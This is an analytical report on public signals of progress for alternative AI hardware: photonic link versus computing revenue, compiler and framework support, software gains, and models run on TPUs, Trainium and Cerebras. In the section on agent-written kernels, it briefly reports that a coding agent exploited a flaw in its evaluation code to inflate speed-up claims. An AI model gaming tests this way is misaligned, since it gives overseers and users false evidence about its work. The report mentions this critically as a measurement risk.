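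The lack of a new PDK is no evidence against any of these chips, or against nearly all near alternatives. Cerebras did need TSMC's help to run wires across the gaps between the chips on a wafer, but the two companies arranged this privately, and no public kit would have revealed it. Reserved capacity is still informative for such designs, since they need wafers and packaging just as other chips do.

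### The main false positive: optical links

Photonic manufacturing is growing fast. Tower Semiconductor (2025) reported $52 million of silicon photonics revenue for the third quarter of 2025, about 70% more than a year earlier. It now aims for annualized revenue of $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2026, five times the 2025 figure, and is extending customer contracts through 2029, according to Globes' *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel* (2026). GlobalFoundries expects about $500 million from silicon photonics in 2026 and an annualized $1 billion by the end of 2027. It plans to roughly triple its capacity in 2027 and says customers have already booked all of it, according to the German stock-market article *GlobalFoundries Aktie* (2026).

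With these production kits, qualified factories and reserved capacity, photonics appears to have passed all four stages in the table, but the customers are buying parts for optical links between digital chips. Tower attributed its growth to demand for link products rated at 400 gigabits to 1.6 terabits a second. GlobalFoundries' expanded agreement with the chip company Marvell covers a related process and is also for optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Data centres need more transceivers as GPU clusters grow, whether or not anyone computes with light, so the likelihood ratio of this growth as a signal for photonic computing is close to 1.

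Links also need much less from the manufacturing process than photonic computers do. In a link, light passes through a few components, and the receiver only has to distinguish a few levels of brightness. In one common photonic computer design, multiplying by an *N* × *N* matrix takes about *N*² interferometers (components that split a beam and recombine it), and the light crosses about 2*N* + 1 of them in a row. A 64 × 64 matrix takes 4,096, with 129 in a row. If each loses 2% of the light, about 7% is left. At 256 × 256, only 0.003% would be left, so a larger array needs better components or a different layout.

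Yield falls as the number of components on a chip grows. Suppose each component has a 99.9% chance of working and a chip needs all of them. About 95% of link chips with 50 components would then work (0.999⁵⁰), but less than 2% of processor arrays with 4,096 would. Engineers can calibrate around some faults, so not every component has to work in practice, but a factory with high yields on link chips could still make hardly any usable processors.

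### Lightelligence's revenue by product

The accounts of Lightelligence, a photonics start-up that sells both products, show how much of the growth comes from computing. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* reported that the company was set to become the first publicly traded one focused on optical computing for AI. It listed in April 2026 under its formal name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are audited. Those for 2026 come from the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which the auditor reviewed but didn't audit.

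| Revenue (million yuan) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 | 60.7 |
| Photonic computing: products | 4.6 | 3.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Photonic computing: services | 33.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Computing as a share of the total | 100% | 22% | 21% | 24% |

Total revenue nearly tripled from 2023 to 2025, but revenue from computing fell by 42%. Links, which the company didn't sell in 2023, accounted for more than the entire increase. Someone who saw only the total would have concluded that photonic computing was taking off.

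Computing revenue in the first half of 2026 was four times that of a year earlier, which is some evidence of progress, but it was still less than $3 million. The 2025 figure for computing product sales also overstates sales of photonic hardware, because it includes a cluster whose servers contain ordinary components as well as photonic cards.

Most known buyers of Lightelligence's computing products are still experimenting. The company says in its prospectus, filed under its Chinese name, 曦智科技, that early adopters typically buy these products for algorithm research, academic work and pilot projects. One research institute in Shanghai spent 11.9 million yuan on them in 2025, more than half of the company's computing revenue that year. Level 2 (paid niche use) excludes purchases for evaluation, so these sales don't clearly reach it. Two products were behind the growth in 2026. The company describes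 one of them, Gazelle, as evaluation hardware. The other is the PACE 2 processor, and the compact machine built around it was first used for access control in Lightelligence's own offices.

Optical links are much further along. Lightelligence's optical switches connect a cluster of several thousand GPUs, and the photonic chip inside them has entered mass production. The same company makes both products, so a lack of photonic expertise can't explain the gap.

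One company's accounts can't settle the question for the whole industry, but estimates for the Chinese market are consistent with them. The prospectus puts 2025 sales at 5.7 billion yuan for the optical links that join chips into one large system and 63.7 million yuan for optical computing, a ratio of about 90 to 1. Lightelligence accounts for about a third of the optical computing sales. China Daily (2026) reports that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects optical chips to grow from less than 0.5% of mainland China's market for AI inference chips to 20% by 2040, but this is a forecast, not an indicator.

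News coverage can hide the difference between selling photonic computing and selling links. When Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a joint laboratory in June 2026, *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described the company as one of China's leading photonic computing start-ups. The description is fair, but it doesn't show that Lightelligence earns about three-quarters of its revenue from links.

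### Whether links help computing anyway

Link factories may still make photonic computing easier, even if computing had no part in their growth. Link sales fund better modulators, cheaper lasers and methods of attaching fibres to chips, all of which a photonic computer can use. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than half of Lightelligence's patents apply to both links and computing, KrASIA reported. Link sales and investors are also, in effect, financing the company's computing work, which occupied about 60% of its research staff at the end of 2025 but brought in only 21% of revenue.

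Like funding, the link boom is a poor indicator even if it helps photonic computing, because the start-ups that fail will have had the same factories available. The boom may also hurt photonic computing. If link customers have booked a foundry's capacity for years ahead, a start-up with small and uncertain orders will find it harder to get wafers. Engineers and managers also have a strong reason to switch to links, which are selling. It is unclear whether the help or the harm is greater, and I would not change my estimate of photonic computing's odds much because of link factories alone.

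### Stronger evidence and how early it comes

A production kit with devices designed for computing would be much more informative. It would model how far a stored weight drifts over weeks and how much neighbouring components disturb each other in a dense array, and include finished cells for whole arrays. Link customers don't need any of this, so a foundry would have little reason to pay to develop it unless it expected orders from computing companies.

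Published yield figures would show whether the chips can be manufactured in volume, if the figures covered full-size arrays from many wafers and counted only chips that met a stated accuracy. A company whose chips mostly fail has a strong incentive not to publish them.

Adding a second foundry is good evidence of competitiveness when a company does it to meet demand, but Lightelligence changed foundries for a different reason. A company in Hsinchu, Taiwan, made some of the chips for PACE 2 and delivered the first wafers in June 2024. After reports of new US restrictions that November, other wafers stayed at the foundry until December 2025, and Lightelligence moved later projects to mainland China. According to the prospectus, the move may require extra test runs. The move shows that the designs can probably be transferred between factories, but it isn't evidence of sales.

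A volume order is the most convincing of the four indicators if the buyer pays a deposit and the order is for processors. In a press release, a photonic company's order for link chips would look almost the same as an order for processors.

Recent cases give a rough idea of the timing. PACE 2 went on sale nine months after its first wafers arrived, and Lightelligence had it in continuous use in its own offices by mid-2026, about two years after they arrived. GlobalFoundries will need 15 to 20 months to start volume production of interposers at an existing site, and expects its next factory to open in 2029. Copying a proven process is faster. In November 2025, Tower was in the late stages of qualifying photonics at a second factory and expected to ship its first production wafers early in 2026. The estimates below combine these intervals and assume that the product succeeds.

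| Signal | Approximate warning before level 3 |
|---|---|
| Production kit with computing devices | 3 to 5 years |
| Published yield for full-size arrays | 2 to 4 years |
| Second foundry, added to meet demand | 2 to 3 years |
| Volume order with a deposit | 1 to 2 years |

None of these comes early enough for a regulator who wants meters built into the new chips. Research kits appear sooner, but many failed technologies had them too. Lightelligence's next processor, PACE 3, is an earlier case to watch. It is planned to have a 256 × 256 array and targets the decode stage of large language models. Its photonic chip has come back from the foundry, but the company still has to package it and test the complete system. If PACE 3 follows PACE 2's timeline, it would go on sale around the middle of 2027, and the company's accounts for the following year would show whether anyone bought it for more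 than research.

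## Support in compilers and AI frameworks

Most buyers have little use for a chip until it runs their models, even if a foundry can make it by the thousand. AI developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. Most write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta released in 2016, and rely on other software to translate their code for the hardware. Much of this software is public, so outsiders can follow a chipmaker's progress on it more easily than they can follow the company's yields or orders.

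### From PyTorch code to the chip

The PyTorch line `y = x @ W` multiplies two tables of numbers. Suppose *x* represents a prompt of 1,600 tokens and *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 weights. The line reaches the chip in five steps:

1. PyTorch checks which device holds the tables and looks up that device's version of the operator, here matrix multiplication. In "eager" mode, it runs the operator immediately and goes on to the next line, which makes mistakes easy to find.
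2. For more speed, the developer calls `torch.compile`. A tool named TorchDynamo then follows the code and records its operators as a graph, so that later tools can work on the whole calculation at once.
3. A compiler turns the graph into a program for one kind of chip. For a GPU, this is usually TorchInductor, which either writes code in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, or calls a ready-made routine from Nvidia. For a TPU, Google's TorchTPU software translates the graph into StableHLO, a standard set of about 110 operations, and Google's XLA compiler does the rest.
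4. The finished program consists of kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation or a few combined ones. A multiplication kernel cuts the tables into tiles that fit the arithmetic units. Ironwood's multipliers form grids of 256 × 256, so *W* becomes 256 tiles.
5. The chip's runtime software moves the data into place and starts the kernels.

*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), written by the TPU's developers, describes the chip's route to framework support. Slides of the same name (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026) show that compilation cut the time for one training step of a small Gemma model on one TPU from 0.64 seconds, when the software ran operators one at a time, to 0.047 seconds.

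A compiler can't make every model fit the hardware. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models split their attention calculation into pieces 64 numbers wide, which suits GPUs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that each piece fills at most a quarter of the multiplier grid on Google's Ironwood chip. Engineers then have to write special kernels or accept the unused capacity.

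A new chip can join this chain at several points:

| Entry point | What the chipmaker supplies | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch device backend | Memory management and its own version of each operator | Ordinary PyTorch code, including eager mode |
| OpenXLA plug-in | A compiler and runtime that accept StableHLO | Programs in JAX, Google's own framework |
| Triton backend | A compiler from Triton to the chip's instructions | Existing Triton kernels, though many need retuning |
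| vLLM hardware plug-in | Code that runs models and manages the KV cache on the chip | The features of a widely used serving program |

PyTorch reserves a slot called PrivateUse1 for outside devices. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, a chipmaker can register its own memory allocator and operators there, and PyTorch then treats the chip like any other device. vLLM is open-source software that batches users' requests and runs the model. Red Hat, which ran vLLM on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs in MLPerf Inference v6.0, reports that twenty submitters used it in that round, up from five in the previous one. A chip that works with vLLM is therefore much easier for a buyer to try.

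An analogue chip could use the same slots, registering only for multiplication by stored weights and leaving everything else to a digital processor. But the tests for these slots require nearly the same result every time, and an analogue chip's results vary.

### A ladder of support

A claim that hardware "supports PyTorch" can mean anything from having a private conversion tool to running a new model on the day of its release. The scale below separates five levels of support.

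| Rung | Cost to the chipmaker | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Private toolkit | A compiler team, and engineers to help each customer | Almost nothing |
| Fork, an altered copy of PyTorch or vLLM | Merging each new release by hand | How far the copy lags behind the original, if it is public |
| Maintained plug-in | One to two years of work, then constant upkeep | Supported versions, bug reports and any published tests |
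| Code that the main project accepts and tests | Review by outsiders, and machines for regular testing | Each change, its reviewers and the test results |
| New models running on release day | Engineers and spare chips before every launch, and early access to the model | The release date and the date of the first working instructions |

The estimate for a plug-in is based on Google's experience with TPUs. Google's first PyTorch software for TPUs took two years, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Cloud TPUs now better support PyTorch* (2020). TorchTPU took about 16 months from a prototype in mid-2025 to its public release. Google already had a mature compiler by then, so a start-up would probably need longer to reach the same quality.

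A chip can skip part of the fourth rung. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025) describes a plug-in route for new accelerators and lists vendors' control over their own schedule as one advantage. Keeping code outside the main project is therefore not a sign of weakness, but a change to PyTorch can break a plug-in without anyone noticing. Futurum's *Can PyTorch’s Cross-Repository CI Relay Solve the Ecosystem’s Hidden Integration Risks?* discusses a relay that the project introduced to connect its automatic tests with those of outside backends. Regular public results from such tests would be good evidence, because the chipmaker can't choose which days to report.

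The top rung is the hardest to fake because it depends on model developers and the maintainers of serving software as well as the chipmaker. In September 2026, vLLM and its main rival, SGLang, focused their release-day support on Nvidia, with passable support for AMD, according to Ibarra and colleagues. That support did not yet extend to the TPU, although Google had long trained frontier models on it. So a chip can reach level 4 inside its maker's company without reaching the top of this ladder. The ladder is a better indicator of whether outside customers will adopt a chip.

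### Google's and Amazon's native PyTorch software

Chipmakers tend to announce easy PyTorch support long before customers get it. In September 2020, Google and Facebook (now Meta) said most standard PyTorch programs would run on TPUs with minimal changes. More than five years later, customers interested in TPUs still saw the software as a bottleneck, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters (*Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, Business Standard). Google had tuned its chips mainly for JAX, which its own developers used.

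TorchTPU removes some obstacles in the older software, which collected operators and compiled them before running anything, and required every chip in a job to run the same program. TorchTPU has a real eager mode and tolerates small differences between programs, such as one process that also writes the log. Google released it as open source in October 2026. Meta says it already uses TorchTPU in production for language models, advertising and recommendations, according to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026). Meta helped build TorchTPU, so it isn't a neutral source. But a failure in its advertising system would cost it money, so production use is far stronger evidence than the promise of 2020.

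Amazon has built its PyTorch software three times, with versions dating from 2019, 2022 and 2025, according to AWS, its cloud division. AWS (2025) announced the latest, TorchNeuron, in December 2025, while it was in private testing, and it became a public beta in October 2026. Reuters' *Amazon launches TorchNeuron to challenge Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026) reports more than 30 early customers. In a test of correctness, Amazon's engineers ran one training script on a conventional chip and on Trainium, changing only the device setting, and the model learned at the same rate on both, according to ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*. Clubic's *Avec TorchNeuron, Amazon ouvre une brèche dans la forteresse logicielle de NVIDIA* points out that Amazon gave no performance figures against rival chips at the launch.

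Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on Google's Ironwood TPU through TorchTPU and vLLM. At 100 tokens a second per user, they estimate a cost of 18 cents per million tokens, against 22 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 28 on its B300. The result is promising, but Google chose the model, and its engineers and others had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for it. All three chips also used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can use 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality, and Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia still leads when they do.

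The comparison also shows how much an outside customer can lose when software is unfinished. Google has for years served its own models with separate groups of TPUs for prefill and decode, but it started bringing this method to outside users only in mid-2026. At low and high response times, Ironwood without this method did about as well per dollar as a GB300 rack with it. At response times in between, the GB300 had an advantage of about 30%.

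### Toolkits for far alternatives

Most public software for far alternatives simulates the hardware. IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, open source since 2020, replaces the layers of a PyTorch model with versions that imitate the noise and drift of analogue memory cells. Researchers use it on ordinary processors and GPUs to train models that tolerate these errors. Extropic's THRML library lets people simulate the company's thermodynamic chips with JAX. A company can release such tools before it has a working chip.

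Neuromorphic software is somewhat further along because several of the chips are on sale or available to researchers. Anyone can run Intel's open-source Lava framework on a normal processor, but Intel gives the parts needed for its Loihi 2 chip only to members of its research programme. In 2024, researchers published a common format, the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation, and used it with seven simulators and four kinds of digital neuromorphic hardware. But it covers networks of spiking units, so it doesn't help anyone run an ordinary language model.

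Most photonic companies are still at the earliest stage of software support, relying on their own software. Q.ANT supplies its own library of functions for its processor, and Lightmatter ran standard networks on its photonic processor with private software.

IBM's engineers have written a PyTorch compiler backend for Spyre, a digital accelerator that IBM sells, so the company clearly knows how to build one. The likelier reason that its analogue software stops at simulation is that it has no analogue product for customers to run. The engineers described the Spyre backend on the PyTorch blog in October 2026. Between mid-October and 10 November, the blog also carried posts on TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs, but none on photonic, analogue or neuromorphic chips.

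### Four measures from public records

Anyone can estimate a chip's position on the ladder from four measures: the share of operators it supports, the share of existing models that run unmodified, the number of days from a model's release to working support, and the number of code changes (commits) from outside the company. The table applies these measures to the TPU and IBM's analogue toolkit.

| Measure | TPU with TorchTPU | IBM's analogue toolkit |
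|---|---|---|
| Operators covered | Share unknown, but a test of 4,315 models found 14 missing | Multiplication by stored weights, in simulation |
| Models that run unmodified | 68.8% of the 4,315 | None on a physical chip through the public toolkit |
| Days from release to support | At least 35 for Kimi K3 | No supported chip, so no date to count to |
| Outside contributions | Several companies, but a public history of under two months | Mostly IBM researchers |

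The operator count depends on what the chipmaker leaves out. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operators, according to *Testing in PrivateUse1 for out-of-tree PyTorch Backends*, a discussion among its developers, but van Greunen and colleagues work with a core set of about 300. Missing operators differ greatly in importance. The 14 missing from TorchTPU stopped 289 models, an average of about 21 per operator.

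For an analogue chip, a better measure is the share of arithmetic it can do. Llama2-7B needs about 13.2 billion operations per token to multiply by its weights. Attention adds about 0.8 billion when there are 1,600 tokens of earlier text, and both numbers in each of its products change as the text grows. The analogue array could therefore do about 94% of the arithmetic at that length, and 86% at the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. One operator accounts for nearly all of that share, but the model can't run unless a digital processor handles the others.

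The 68.8% success rate also depends on which failures are counted. Besides the 289 models with missing operators, 19 failed because of bugs in TorchTPU, and 1,039 because of problems with the test script, the system or the models. Excluding those 1,039 raises the success rate to 91%. Both figures are defensible, so a chipmaker could publish either. The "ran" category also includes any model that worked, however slowly. Amazon tests each TorchNeuron release on hundreds of thousands of models, according to Clubic, but that figure doesn't measure what share of them pass.

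The number of days a chipmaker takes to support a new model is harder to manipulate. SemiAnalysis published an article on the open model Kimi K3 on 3 August 2026. On 7 September, Google still only planned to support it on TorchTPU, so support was going to take at least 35 days. Amazon's SGLang plug-in listed the model in a preview on 12 November (AWS, 2026), so support there took at least 101 days, though some customers may have made it work earlier in private. One model is a small sample, and an observer should choose the list of models in advance so that the chipmaker can't point only to the ones it supported quickly.

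Commits from outside the chip's vendor show whether other developers think the chip is worth their time. An observer can sort a project's public commit history by author and employer, but should separate volunteers and customers from paid partners. LMSYS (2026) reports that RadixArk, which helps maintain SGLang, is one of Google's partners in bringing SGLang to TPUs. RadixArk's work still matters because SGLang has more than 1,700 contributors who might maintain the TPU code later. Continued fixes from companies that only rent TPUs would be stronger evidence.

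### Gains from software alone

Better software can change a chip's results as much as a new generation of hardware. The following gains all came on unchanged chips:

| Chip and task | Comparison | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, DeepSeek-R1, server | MLPerf Inference v5.1 to v6.0 | 2.77-fold | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia GB300, DeepSeek-R1, offline | Same | 1.68-fold | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, server | Same | 1.52-fold | NVIDIA |
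| Nvidia GPUs, training | MLPerf Training v6.1 against earlier software | 20 to 85% | Schilling |
| AMD GPUs, training | Same | About 20% | Schilling |
| Trainium, GPT-OSS-120B | Amazon's August and October 2026 releases | Up to 2.5-fold | AWS |

The DeepSeek-R1 server result rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second per GPU in six months. Nebius, a cloud company, submitted the newer result. NVIDIA attributes the gain to faster kernels, combining several kernels into one, and spreading attention work more evenly across GPUs. Hardware improving 1.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, would take more than two years to produce a gain this large.

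Gains this large are unlikely every six months. DeepSeek-R1 was new to MLPerf in the earlier round, so engineers had had little time to tune for it. The older Llama model improved less. The gain was also larger in the server test than in the offline test, probably because the server test has time limits, and a moderately faster system can sometimes meet them with much larger batches. A routine update may bring a far smaller gain. Upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software on the same B200 machines raised one result by 9%, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0*.

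A challenger's early results understate what its chip can do, by an unknown amount, because its software is still immature. Suppose a new chip starts at half a GPU's speed and better software makes it 2.5 times as fast. If better software also makes the GPU 1.5 times as fast in the same period, the new chip reaches 83% of the GPU's speed. To catch up, the challenger has to keep improving its software faster than Nvidia, which has many more engineers and users looking for bottlenecks. If the challenger published results for the same model and hardware every few months, outsiders could see whether it was catching up.

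### Kernels written by coding agents

Good software support has been a fairly costly signal because it required scarce engineers, and companies had little reason to pay for them unless they expected customers. Coding agents now write and tune kernels. If they make support cheap, companies with weak chips can offer it too, and good support becomes weaker evidence that a chip is competitive.

There is good evidence that porting is getting easier. At the end of 2025, Meta engineers described TritorX, an agent system that wrote Triton kernels for 481 PyTorch operators on Meta's own accelerator, all of which passed PyTorch's standard tests. The system also works with simulators of future chips, so a company could have broad operator coverage before it has any hardware. In August 2026, AWS released instructions for coding agents to port models from the Hugging Face library to Trainium's version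 of vLLM from start to finish. Google has a similar set of agent tools for TPUs in preview. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither announcement shows how often the ports work without human help.

Agents should be especially good at tuning, because speed is easy to measure. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case where changing the block sizes in an attention kernel made decoding on Ironwood almost 50% faster for a small model. An agent can try thousands of such settings overnight. Even the hundreds of engineering hours spent on Qwen3.5 are only a few months of one person's work, a small cost for a company that sells whole data centres of chips.

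Checking the result is harder. PyTorch's tests compare an accelerator's answers with those of an ordinary processor, but its developers have not settled how large a numerical difference is acceptable or how many inputs a test should cover. If each of 481 kernels had a 0.1% chance of a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault would be 38%. Agents can also exploit weak tests. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct its claims of very large speed-ups after outsiders found that its kernel-writing system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. Agents have improved greatly since then, but stronger agents can also find subtler flaws in tests.

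Numerical errors don't always cause a crash. In October 2026, Amazon changed the default 8-bit number format in two of its multiplication routines from one with a wider range to one with greater precision, and warned that this alters results without raising an error. A developer might notice only when a long training run went slightly wrong, and would then have to work out whether the model, the data or the chip was the cause. Frontier developers therefore have good reason to wait until others have used a chip for months before they risk such a run on it.

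For analogue chips, making kernels easier to write solves only a small part of the problem. Two chips of the same design produce slightly different outputs, and each chip's outputs change as its stored weights drift. Engineers have to test many chips over weeks, then recalibrate them or retrain the model to tolerate the errors. An AI agent can write the calibration code and analyse the measurements, but it can't shorten a month-long test of drift.

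The argument about agents is therefore right about the lower rungs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of successful chips and 20% of failures used to have a working plug-in, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If agents raise these shares to 98% and 60%, the ratio drops to about 1.6. But the absence of a plug-in becomes stronger evidence of failure. It used to cut the odds of success to an eighth of what they were (10% / 80%) and would now cut them to a twentieth (2% / 40%), because a company with a working digital chip has fewer reasons to lack a plug-in.

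Production use by an outside customer should keep most of its value as an indicator when AI agents can write the code, because the customer must also trust the results. A public plug-in for a photonic or analogue chip would still be informative if its nightly tests ran current language models on physical chips and reported accuracy over several months, since the chips would have to pass those tests even if agents wrote all of the plug-in's code.

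## Large models trained or served on the new hardware

Companies treat the first large language model on their hardware as a milestone, because customers buy chips to run such models. The claim "the model runs on our chip" usually has its ordinary meaning for a near alternative, but for a far alternative it can mean that light or an analogue memory array did less than 1% of the arithmetic and a GPU did the rest.

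### What "end to end" means

A trained model runs end to end on a chip if that chip, or several of the same kind, runs every layer in both prefill and decode with the model's published weights. The company may round the weights if it discloses how. A host processor may split the text into tokens, schedule requests and pick each token from the model's probabilities. Training is end to end if the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates all happen on the chip, from random starting weights to the finished model.

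Photonic and analogue chips always rely on digital circuits for the operations that light or an analogue array can't perform. They therefore need a second measure, the share *s* of the model's operations that the light or the array does perform. If arithmetic limits the model's speed, even an infinitely fast device can make the whole model at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. In Llama2-7B with 1,600 tokens of earlier text, multiplication by stored weights is about 94% of the arithmetic, so moving all of it to light could make the model up to 17 times as fast. Most of the other 6% is attention, in which the model compares tokens with each other. Moving only attention would make the model at most about 6% faster.

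Several lesser achievements can sound the same in a press release:

| What happened | Possible wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One layer or one operation ran on the chip | "Runs a language model" | Most of the arithmetic |
| A GPU did most of the work | "Hybrid system" | Evidence that the new chip made the job faster or cheaper |
| The company ran a very small model | "Runs transformers" | The memory and links that a large model needs |
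| Engineers changed the model to suit the chip | "A leaner architecture" | A comparison with a good GPU model at equal accuracy |
| The chip fine-tuned a model trained elsewhere | "Trains language models" | Nearly all of the training |
| The company showed the model at a trade fair | "Live demonstration" | Cost, reliability and many simultaneous users |
| Customers pay to send requests every day | "In production" | The share of the developer's traffic |

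Fine-tuning is the easiest of these to mistake for a more demanding workload. Many methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total, in a few hours on a few chips.

### Why training is the harder test

Training needs three matrix products for each layer, while inference needs one. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for a layer with weights *W* and inputs *X*. The forward pass computes *WX*. The backward pass takes the layer's error *δ* and computes *W*ᵀ*δ*, which passes the error to the previous layer, and *δX*ᵀ, which determines how to change each weight. A photonic or analogue chip that stores *W* in its components must therefore also be able to apply its transpose, *W*ᵀ. Computing *δX*ᵀ doesn't use the stored weights, and both *δ* and *X* change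 with every batch. Errors can also be negative, but the brightness of light can't, so many photonic designs need extra hardware to represent the sign.

Training also requires precisely stored weights. In the 16-bit format that most developers train with, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so rounding wipes out any change smaller than 1/256. Most updates are far smaller than that, so developers keep a second copy of every weight at 32 bits. An analogue cell with 16 levels would lose any update below about 3% of its range, so it would also need a precise digital copy, and the system would have to rewrite the cells as that copy changed.

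The usual training algorithm, Adam, also stores two running averages per weight. With the gradient and both copies of the weight, this comes to about 16 bytes per weight. A 70-billion-weight model needs 1.12 terabytes during training, not counting the layer inputs that the chips must save for the backward pass. Serving the same model with 4-bit weights takes 35 gigabytes. Cerebras's wafer could hold the 4-bit weights but not the 1.12 terabytes needed for training, and the company uses external memory for training.

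Training also depends more than serving does on the links between chips. A company can serve a model by running thousands of separate copies that never communicate. In training, groups of chips process different text and have to average their gradients before the next step. At 2 bytes per weight, each copy of a 70-billion-weight model contributes 140 gigabytes of gradients at each step.

A failed chip can stop an entire training job, whereas in a serving fleet it loses only a few requests. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, or about one every three hours. That is about one failure per GPU every 5.8 years, counting faults anywhere in the system. If each new chip failed once a year, which might be tolerable in a laboratory, a job of the same size would stop about every 32 minutes.

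Hardware that can serve a large model may still be unable to train one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The training attempt failed even though Ascend is a digital chip from a large manufacturer with years of software behind it.

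### Google's TPU was in use before outsiders knew of it

Google began its TPU project in 2013, after its engineers calculated that speech recognition could double its computing needs if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that the team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It entered Google's data centres in 2015. Google later said it had real applications running at speed within 22 days of testing the first silicon.

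AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but Google did not disclose until May that the program had been running on TPUs. It published a detailed account of the chip the following year. By then the chip was 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and CPU it was compared with, on programs that represented 95% of the neural network inference in Google's data centres. Anyone relying on public evidence in early 2016 would have put the TPU below level 1, although Google was already using it to serve its users.

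The first TPU could only do inference. Google announced a second version that could train models in 2017, and in 2018 it published BERT, a TPU-trained model that was then one of the best language models. So about three years passed between Google's first internal use of a TPU and its training of a leading model on TPUs, and outsiders knew about the chip for roughly two of those years. A hyperscaler that was as secretive today could give observers even less notice, because it could buy a finished design or hire people who have already developed such chips.

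In its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google says it trained the models on TPU v5p chips in groups of 8,960, spread over several data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the software continued with fewer chips after a delay of tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) also lists TPUs as the training hardware.

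Faulty chips would be harder to detect in analogue and photonic training. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without any error message. The Gemini 2.5 report describes how Google's system caught these errors by repeating suspicious training steps and comparing the results from each chip. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real fault. The method relies on a healthy chip giving exactly the same answer twice, which an analogue chip doesn't do, so developers would need another way to distinguish a broken chip from a healthy but noisy one.

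### Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic is the most informative outside user of near alternatives because it serves Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and so can compare them. The best public evidence of this is a report on three bugs that Anthropic published in September 2025, after users complained about worse answers. A wrong setting on the TPU servers had made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Another bug came from Google's XLA compiler, which could drop the most probable next token when different parts of the calculation used different precision. The report is much stronger evidence than a customer's quotation in a supplier's press release, because Anthropic had no reason to invent such faults and they could affect users only if the TPUs were handling real traffic.

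Software for new hardware can still have errors once it is in production use. For example, Anthropic's standard evaluations missed faults in its production software, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The public evidence on training is less specific. Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips to build and deploy Claude. A cluster that large is very unlikely to be just a demonstration. But "build" could mean smaller experiments, reinforcement learning or producing training data, rather than the main training run that level 4 requires. Trainium has very probably reached level 3 and may well have reached level 4. The TPU's record is clearer because Google names the chip for each model.

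### OpenAI's models on Cerebras

In August 2025, Cerebras put gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on its public service and reported a speed of 3,000 tokens a second. It described this as "full-model inference", which meets the definition of end to end. Anyone could get an account and test the claim. The speed is a little less surprising than the model's name suggests, because the model uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 117 billion weights for each token, so it reads far less from memory than a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

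A developer that puts its own commercial models on a chip gives some evidence of what it thinks of the hardware, whereas the use of its open-weight models there gives none. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small, fast coding model, on Cerebras chips in February 2026, and in August it previewed Ultrafast, a faster service tier for its much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the company lacked the capacity to support a broad rollout of Ultrafast (CNA, 2026).

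Cerebras took a year to go from serving an open-weight model to serving a preview of a major commercial one, but it hasn't clearly reached level 3, which requires a substantial share of the developer's traffic. Its sales suggest that limited capacity is the reason. They were $231 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same period. There are two possible explanations for the capacity shortage. Feldman blames a lack of data-centre space across the industry, which would mean that demand is strong. But a wafer-scale system may also need so much hardware per user that a broad rollout would be expensive even with enough space. Both could be true, but they have very different implications for how much of the market Cerebras can win. If the company adds capacity in 2027 and OpenAI still offers the tier only to a few customers, cost is the more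 likely explanation.

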